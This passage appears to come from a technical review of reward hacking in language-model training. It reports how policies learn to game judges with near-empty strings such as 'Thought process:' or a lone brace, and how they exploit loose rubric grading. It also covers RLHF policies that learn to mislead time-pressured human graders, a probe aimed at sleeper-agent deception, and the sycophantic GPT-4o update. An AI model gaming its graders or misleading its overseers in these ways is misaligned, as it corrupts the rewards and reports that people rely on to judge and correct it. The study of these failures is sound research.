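Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and Multi-sub RM, a fine-tuned checker, are within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, so an accuracy test alone would give a developer almost no reason to choose between them. On MATH, however, Qwen2.5-72B accepts an empty opening as a correct answer 87.8% of the time, compared with 22.3% for GPT-4o and 0.3% for Multi-sub RM.

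GPT-4o also supplied the reference score in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Because it sometimes accepts empty answers, it will tend to miss gaming, so the gap they measured may understate the problem.

Newer judges accept this phrase less often, though not consistently. Claude 4 Sonnet, from 2025, almost never accepted it on general questions but did on 34.4% of problems from the AIME, a harder mathematics competition, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4o. Acceptance does not change consistently with model size either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model accepted a set of ten near-empty replies least often, but it was also a very poor judge. Acceptance rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

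Lyu and colleagues tested two open models released in 2026, with their reasoning mode turned off, on 471 mathematics problems. They included the older Qwen2.5-7B for comparison.

| Judge | Accepts "Thought process:" (%) | Accepts "{" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 86 | 69 |
| Qwen3.6-35B (2026) | 3.2 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 1.5 | 0 |

The first 2026 model rejects the phrase that ruined Zhao and colleagues' run but accepts the brace more often than its predecessor does. The second accepts almost nothing, so Lyu and colleagues did not train a policy against it. They did train against Qwen3.6-35B, one of three judges held back to test their predictions, and the policy gamed the judge in five of those nine runs. They chose judges small enough to share one graphics processor with the policy, so these results are weak evidence about the largest current models.

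The two studies also report different acceptance rates for Qwen2.5-7B. It accepts "Thought process:" 24.2% of the time on MATH in one study and 86% of the time in the other, which used different problems and judge instructions. An acceptance rate therefore applies to a judge and its prompt together, so developers need to measure it with the exact prompt they will use in training.

### Why accuracy tests miss the weakness

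One explanation is that accuracy tests contain almost no degenerate answers, because models rarely write them before training rewards them. When Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 responses from their policy before any fine-tuning, only 19 matched one of 14 known patterns. At that rate, a test with 8,000 answers would contain about one degenerate answer. A checker could accept every such answer and lose only about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. The Sudoku classifier in the previous section had a similar weakness.

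An overall error rate counts all wrong acceptances equally, although some are far easier to exploit than others. *Wrong the Same Way* tests this with 64 prompts and a checker that accepts exactly one wrong answer for each. The error rate is therefore the same in every version of the experiment, but the number of prompts that share the same accepted wrong answer varies. Gaming increases as that number rises. If a checker wrongly accepts 12 for one problem and 7 for another, the policy has to learn each mistake separately, but if it accepts "{" for both, reward on one problem makes the same output more likely on the other.

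Accuracy is still worth measuring. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges with 81% accuracy or lower made a policy worse than its starting point, while judges with 92% or higher improved it. Low accuracy is a good reason to reject a checker, but high accuracy is little help in predicting how the checker will respond to outputs that appear only during training. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, accuracy was worse than chance at predicting which patterns the policy would exploit. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because accuracy is a single number for each judge and so can't distinguish between patterns. Predictions are much better when they use both how often the policy writes each pattern and how often the judge accepts it, as a later section explains.

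### Whether written reasoning is the weak point

Huang and colleagues offer two reasons why some checkers are more vulnerable than others. First, many checkers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and a strange answer, such as the brace, can steer that reasoning. Second, a model trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones may learn to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

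Results from Zhao and colleagues help separate these explanations. In their standard setup, they asked general-purpose judges for only "YES" or "NO". In another version, they had the judge reason step by step five times and took the majority verdict. The table shows how often different checkers accepted "Thought process:" on MATH.

| Checker | Verdict only (%) | Reasoning first (%) |
|---|---|---|
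| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 24.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 87.8 | 84.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B, prompted | 89.3 | 48.9 |
| Multi-sub RM, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3 | – |
| General-Verifier, fine-tuned | – | 55.2 |

Reasoning more than doubled the rate for one judge, nearly halved it for another and made little difference to the third. The results also varied by subject. On general questions, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 67.0% to 6.7%. Steerable reasoning therefore can't be the whole explanation. The judge in the collapsed run was also a general-purpose model, and such models readily accepted the phrase even when they gave only a verdict.

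The evidence for the second reason is stronger. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on labelled answers to make Multi-sub RM cut its acceptance rate from 24.2% to 0.3%, even though the labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts the phrase most of the time. General-Verifier was also fine-tuned, but it writes out its reasoning and still accepts the phrase more than half the time. It is also smaller and was trained on different data, so this is not a clean comparison. The safest checkers so far combine fine-tuning with a verdict given without written reasoning.

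Zhao and colleagues propose another reason, which applies mainly to large judges. A capable model may solve the question itself and compare the correct answer with its own solution, ignoring what the policy wrote. They occasionally saw Claude 4 Sonnet do this. If this is right, hiding the question should help, since the judge would have nothing to solve. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of "Thought process:" on MATH fell from 87.8% to 1.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell only from 24.2% to 12.1%. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the larger judge still accepted the phrase 53.6% of the time.

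Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt is not a reliable defence, although it is easy to do and Zhao and colleagues recommend it for mathematics. Lyu and colleagues left the question out when they used Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, and it still accepted the phrase on 86% of problems.

The effect of the question also complicates Huang and colleagues' main comparison. Their fine-tuned checker saw the question, while the untuned one saw only the two answers. Lyu and colleagues reused these prompts. Neither study tested both checkers with the same prompt, so some of the fine-tuned checker's extra vulnerability may come from the prompt rather than from fine-tuning.

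### Checkers that output only a verdict

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy using xVerify-3B, a fine-tuned checker that gives a verdict without reasoning, as the second stage of their hybrid. At the seven checkpoints they report, up to step 550, the training reward never exceeded the reference score by more than 0.004. With R1-Distill-Verifier, the two scores had clearly diverged by about step 450.

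The policy reached 21.7% accuracy on 2024 AIME problems, slightly above the best earlier hybrid's 20.4%. This difference means little, because accuracy in the same run had dropped to 16.2% only 150 steps earlier. The close agreement between the two scores is better evidence, but it comes from a single run.

Lyu and colleagues gave a smaller version, xVerify-0.5B, a harder test. Their starting policies already produced degenerate patterns occasionally, and the same policies gamed other checkers. In six runs against xVerify, none of the patterns became common. xVerify had accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 0.4% of problems, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. But Lyu and colleagues looked only for those 14 kinds of pattern, so they could have missed a new one. Huang and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o would probably have caught a new pattern, unless GPT-4o accepted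 it too.

A model checker that resists gaming is not necessarily much better than a rule-based one. According to Gupta and Joshi, xVerify's developers found it far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but only 0.8 points better as a source of reward. A model checker may add little for mathematics with short answers, where rules already recognise most correct answers. There is a stronger case for using one on subjects like those in WebInstruct-Verified, where rules miss around half of the correct answers.

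### Training on truncated answers

Another remedy is to train the checker on degenerate answers labelled as wrong. Zhao and colleagues started with the 160,000 labelled answers used to train Multi-sub RM. They had GPT-4o mini solve 20,000 of the questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled all of these sentences as wrong. A typical one begins "To solve the problem, we need to find the sets A and B" and then mentions their intersection. They made sure that the added sentences included none of the phrases used for testing. They then fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the combined data and called them Master-RMs.

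| Checker | "Thought process:" on MATH (%) | "Thought process:" on NaturalReasoning (%) | Accuracy on VerifyBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 24.2 | 20.3 | 89.1 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.3 | 10.9 | 95.0 |
| Master-RM, 7B | 0.0 | 2.0 | 94.5 |
| Master-RM, 32B | 0.0 | 2.8 | 95.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning had already removed nearly all of the problem on mathematics. The truncated answers helped more on open-ended questions, where they cut the rate from 10.9% to 2.0% for the model of the same size. They had little effect on ordinary judging. The 7-billion-parameter Master-RM was slightly less accurate than Multi-sub RM on VerifyBench but more accurate on its harder version (84.4% against 82.5%).

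Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against a Master-RM, so these results show that it rejects a known kind of output, but not whether a policy would find another kind that it accepts. The truncated answers all come from the beginning of a solution. Zhao and colleagues note that similar cues, such as remarks about checking the work, can also appear near the end, and they leave those for future research.

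Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that did test a similar remedy during training. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, five of ten policies trained on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that took over within about 170 steps. The researchers searched for short strings that the judge would wrongly accept and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. With the fine-tuned judge, average wrong acceptances per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen across two datasets recurred. But the researchers searched again and found new strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

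## Rubrics for open-ended answers

A patient's question about checkups after heart surgery has no single correct answer for a verifier to match. For such questions, developers increasingly use a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model use a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. They tested a policy trained on these rubrics on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria. It scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10.

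In their best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. Most later work has the judge mark each criterion separately and adds up the weights, which makes the reward easier to inspect.

### From a checklist to a reward

Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge's verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it does not. The reward is

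$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient with a new stent who asks how often to have checkups and whether this depends on the region. The policy replied that guidelines differ between regions. It gave no schedule and did not ask where the patient lived, but the judge credited it with asking. The table adds three invented criteria and uses the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential, important and optional criteria and to pitfalls.

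| Criterion | Weight | Correct verdict | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a checkup schedule | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks where the patient lives | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Advises staying in touch with a cardiologist | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| States something medically false | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The answer should score (0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9, or 0.41, but it scores (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9, or 0.66. A competing answer that gives a correct schedule but fails the next two criteria would also score 0.66. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so this one wrong verdict removes the useful answer's advantage over the evasive one.

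### Exploitation under a weak and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's progress consists of such errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, with rubrics generated by language models. In each field, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the same rubrics to produce the reference score.

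Their main measure is the exploitation rate, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects. At checkpoint $t$ it is

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum w\, N^{(t)} J^{(t)}}{\sum w\, N^{(t)}},$$

where the sums run over every criterion of 300 test questions. $N^{(t)}$ is 1 if the training judge credits a criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. $J^{(t)}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

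| Training judge | Field | Agreement with panel before training (%) | Credited by the judge but not the panel (%) | Exploitation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 39, rising to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 63, rising to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 15–21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 19–28, no upward trend |

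By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, almost two thirds of the new credit went to content that no panel member could find in the answer. The training reward was still rising, but the panel's score had levelled off at about 0.38 and then fallen to 0.36. HealthBench scores also rose and then fell, from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then to 27.7% by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, HealthBench scores reached 31.9% and stayed close to that level. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates rose by about as much as the smaller policy's.

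Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is good evidence of gaming, but the steady rate under GPT-OSS-120B is harder to interpret. A policy's answers change between checkpoints, so a judge with a fixed error rate will always grant some new credit by mistake, even if the policy learns nothing from it. The panel may also be wrong in some of the cases counted as the judge's mistakes. On a separate set of answers graded by medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did (F1 of 80.2, compared with 79.7 to 80.9). However, the measure counts only unanimous rejections, so it misses any mistaken credit that even one panel member also granted.

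### How judges misread a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs and sorted them into three kinds:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. For instance, one criterion requires the answer to say that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood. A judge that accepts the first half alone makes this mistake.
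- In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as stated. It inferred a claim from context, or accepted a recommendation without the explanation that the criterion required.
- In 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely, accepting a related concept or simply the right topic.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy apparently got better at triggering mistakes the judges already made, rather than finding new kinds. But one language model diagnosed each case and another sorted the diagnoses, so part of the similarity may come from the sorting.

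Judges can credit an answer for meeting a criterion even after the content that met it is removed. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove whatever satisfied it, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of the cases it had credited before the edit, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed the generic statements and left the required content, these rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate by only 11 percentage points more than removing the generic statements did. The edited answers were still fluent and on topic, unlike the near-empty replies that judges wrongly credit in mathematics.

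Several such errors usually occur together in real training, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test bed with known biases planted in the judge, which they describe in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric omits something important. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

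The panel also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The size of the overall decline depends partly on the judges' instructions, which told them to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A reader who cares more about coverage might see less harm. The same comparison on HealthBench's questions showed a much smaller overall decline of 0.24 points. In a comparison across all four runs, using a better judge during training cut the overall decline from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but did not eliminate it.

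Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics give too much weight to what an answer includes and too little to what it should avoid. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on "presence" criteria, which ask for something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear style, and 8.6% was on "absence" criteria, which ask the answer to avoid errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share for safety disclaimers alone rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of absence criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

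This evidence is correlational. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints on the same question, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But all three quantities rise as training continues, so another effect of training could be causing the increases. The team did not test the explanation directly by rebalancing the rubrics and training again. The correlation between presence criteria met and the *share* of claims that were false was almost exactly zero. The longer answers probably contained more errors because they made more claims, not because each claim was less reliable.

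Later researchers did change the reward. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same starting model on the same question sets. They describe the usual reward as pure recall, since it measures how much of the desired content an answer covers. They add precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both correct and needed for the rubric, and combine the two:

$$R_{\text{new}} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}.$$

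$P$ is precision, $C$ is coverage, the usual rubric reward, and $\beta$ sets how much coverage counts relative to precision. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that covers 80% of the rubric gets 0.32 if a fifth of its sentences are correct and needed, and 0.69 if three fifths are. GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the policy trained on coverage alone to the original model on 10.6% of medical questions. It preferred the policy trained with the new reward to the original model on 68.0%. The new reward left coverage about the same and made answers 2.6 times shorter.

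This result supports the explanation that the missing penalties caused much of the problem. The judge was instructed to value correctness and brevity, which the new reward also measures, but Ryu and colleagues report that the preference held under other instructions too.

How a rubric's points are added up can also make answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on physicians' criteria kept out of training. Rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of them required that advice to seek care not be buried in text.

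Length alone did not explain the fall, because cutting answers by 42% brought no improvement. About a third of the loss disappeared when the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, were grouped so that an answer earned a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it. When points are simply added, a policy can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy advice. Scoring the whole list at once, as in Gunjal and colleagues' best version, recovered nearly 40% of the loss. A fuller grouping method, which also voids a group's points for faults such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model. The problem does not affect every subject, since on writing tasks judges without a rubric almost always preferred the policy trained with simple addition of points.

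A rubric can also require a false answer. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), one task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the supplied evidence gave no basis for one. A model-written rubric awarded full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that there had been no trials. An answer that followed the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the figure could not be derived scored 36. Across eleven rubric-writing models, such exploits succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 unanswerable tasks. These rates depend heavily on the checker that decides whether an answer is dishonest. With one model's rubrics and the answers held fixed, changing the checker raised the rate on a harder subset from 33.3% to as much as 75.6%.

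One way to catch such faults is to attack each rubric before training. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model first to write bad answers that earn full marks, then to revise the criteria so that they reject those answers. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as France's capital will accept one that also places Paris in Asia. Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics.

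### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

The exploitation rate requires three expensive judges at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also propose the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. They put the rubric $C$ in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers to each of 300 questions, and measure how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. The gap is

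$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)}\big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If the policy gives each token a typical probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, $\Delta$ is $\ln(0.40/0.50)$, or about −0.22. As the policy learns to write unprompted what the rubric would have led it to write, $\Delta$ rises towards zero.

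The comparison works because the policy is already good at following a rubric that it can see. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the rubric was in its prompt, about twice the highest score that training with GPT-4o-mini achieved without the rubric in the prompt. The score with the rubric stayed at that level throughout training, so a shrinking gap meant that the policy's answers without the rubric were improving.

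In the four runs, the gap $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's scores at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two quantities that both rise for much of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, $\Delta$ peaked in mid-training, within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training reward peaked near the end. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak.

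The gap is useful for detecting when a policy has begun to game its judge, but not for detecting faults in the rubric, because it measures progress towards following that rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without the rubric.

### Rubric dropout

Stopping early limits the damage but also ends any further learning. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make longer training safer. At each step, they randomly remove a fraction $f$ of a rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and compute the reward from the rest. They score all answers to the same question with the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. Tests use the full rubric.

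Dropping criteria at random is meant to make shortcuts unreliable. Suppose $f$ is 0.5, and two answers each lead their group by 4 points before normalisation. One gains all 4 points on a single criterion, while the other gains 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion is dropped independently, both keep an average lead of 2 points. The first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from an answer that depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

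They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is at least 20 times as expensive per token, for the reference score. They tested the policies on HealthBench's hardest conversations and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table gives the reference score in per cent, first at its peak without dropout and then averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and field | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
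|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In every row, the peak score without dropout was higher than the late-training score with dropout, so dropout is most useful when developers can't locate the peak. Dropout also can't fix omissions in a rubric, because it only removes criteria at random. The reference judge graded against rubrics too, so the scores don't show whether dropout reduces harms that appear only when judges grade without a rubric.

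The science gains are fairly large, at up to 7 points, but the medical ones may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice, and the late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, the second no better than the 23.2 without dropout. Almost every other setting had a single run. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter policy did slightly worse with 60% dropout than with none, probably because too few criteria remained to describe a good answer.

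Rubrics often state the same requirement in several criteria, which weakens dropout. If three criteria state the same requirement, dropping each with probability 0.5 removes the requirement entirely only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together, which removes the requirement half the time. They report late scores 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with ordinary dropout. The largest gain comes from the policy with repeated runs, but in the earlier pair of those runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

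## People as the graders

Human graders have a false-positive rate, just as verifiers and judges do. They would never accept a lone brace as the solution to a maths problem, but with three minutes to grade a long document, they can't check everything and will approve some wrong answers because they look right.

Suppose a policy answers correctly with probability $p$, and a person approves a share $t$ of the correct answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The average approval is

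$$A = p\,t + (1-p)\,f.$$

Training can raise $A$ by making more answers correct, which raises $p$, or by making wrong answers more convincing, which raises $f$. With invented values of $p = 0.5$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.4$, adding 0.1 to either $p$ or $f$ raises approval from 0.65 to 0.70. If the questions are hard for the policy, it may learn to argue more convincingly long before its answers become more accurate. Raising $p$ also increases approval less as wrong answers become more convincing. Once $f$ reaches 0.7, adding 0.1 to $p$ raises approval by only 0.02.

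In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model usually scores outputs in place of people during training. Some of the reward model's errors, such as giving higher scores to outputs with ellipses, are obvious to any reader. The errors it shares with people are harder to find, because a developer who reads a few outputs is likely to make the same mistakes.

### Convincing wrong answers

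Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the policy wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

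The team trained the reading policy, based on Llama-2-7B, with two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest of the official tests, which number 34 on average. The team chose this reward to imitate the graders, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

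The table shows how human judgements changed after training. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Graders' error rate (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
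| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reproduces the result, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the reward from general votes. With the task-specific reward, the readers' judgements ended up less accurate than random guessing.

Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced attention alone does not explain the rise in errors. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the graders, depending on the setting.

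Their comments help explain what changed. Both versions of the reading policy invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained policy argued more consistently and included plausible statistics. The trained programming policy wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so graders relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One faulty program passed every test its grader wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

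As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on true correctness. Correctness rose, and false positives increased much less than under the flawed reward. The problem therefore seems to lie in that reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

### A probe for deliberate deception

The team also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. An earlier version of this method had achieved an AUROC of 99.3% on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad output above a random good one, so guessing scores 50%.

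The original probe compares a model's activations when it answers "yes" and "no" to whether it is a helpful AI. Wen and colleagues strengthened it with a small neural network and searched over many settings. Even the best version did little better than guessing on the policy they had trained.

One possible reason is that a sleeper agent behaves in two distinct ways, depending on whether the trigger is present, while RLHF made this policy's ordinary answers more persuasive. The policy may not represent its wrong answers as wrong. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and another kind of probe might succeed. But it does show that a detector's success on deliberately planted deception is poor evidence that it will catch misleading answers that arise from flawed rewards.

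### Faults in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), inspected the code and found that the reading policy could rarely work out the right answer. The code cut each passage to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, not the passage. Since they couldn't recognise the right answer either, the policy had little to learn except persuasion.

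When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with general votes, they first reproduced the original pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. Their policy also gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave the full passages to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

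They attribute the original gaming entirely to the missing information, but one of their runs complicates this. With the new model and prompts but the old shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall, so by their definition the gaming had already disappeared. The original fall was under two points, though, and flat accuracy is not very different. They did not repeat the human study, which would have tested the more important question of whether people became easier to fool.

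The original team replied that it left out the information deliberately, because people under time pressure can't check a long passage either. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentions this choice, and that the earlier studies it follows gave judges other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations. The original team's point about hurried graders is somewhat persuasive, but it doesn't justify withholding most of the passage from the policy, which a developer would normally try to avoid.

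No one disputes the figures showing that graders accepted far more wrong answers from the trained policies. After the critique, however, the claim that ordinary RLHF produces an effect of this size no longer holds for the reading task. The programming result is less affected, since the experiment's code shortened only about a third of the problem descriptions. But that code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that graders found hard to read, and no one has rerun the experiment without the limits. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

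*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In the study's shopping test, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with technically true statements).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem appeared in a deployed product when its users were the graders. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

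OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. The GPT-4o update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

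The checks before release mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and released the model based on the user results. Those results could not serve as a reference score, because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. Users who reward flattery with a thumbs-up will probably also prefer the flattering model in a trial.

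The update is a fairly clear case of gaming, since OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage flattery. The role of the thumbs ratings is less certain, because the update combined several changes, including new uses of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

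Agreeable answers can also be less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to respond more warmly. Error rates on safety-critical tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models more often confirmed users' false beliefs, especially when users expressed sadness. They trained for warmth directly, not for approval, so the study shows that a warmer style can make models less reliable, but not how often user ratings lead to that style.

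### Pleasing voters on public leaderboards

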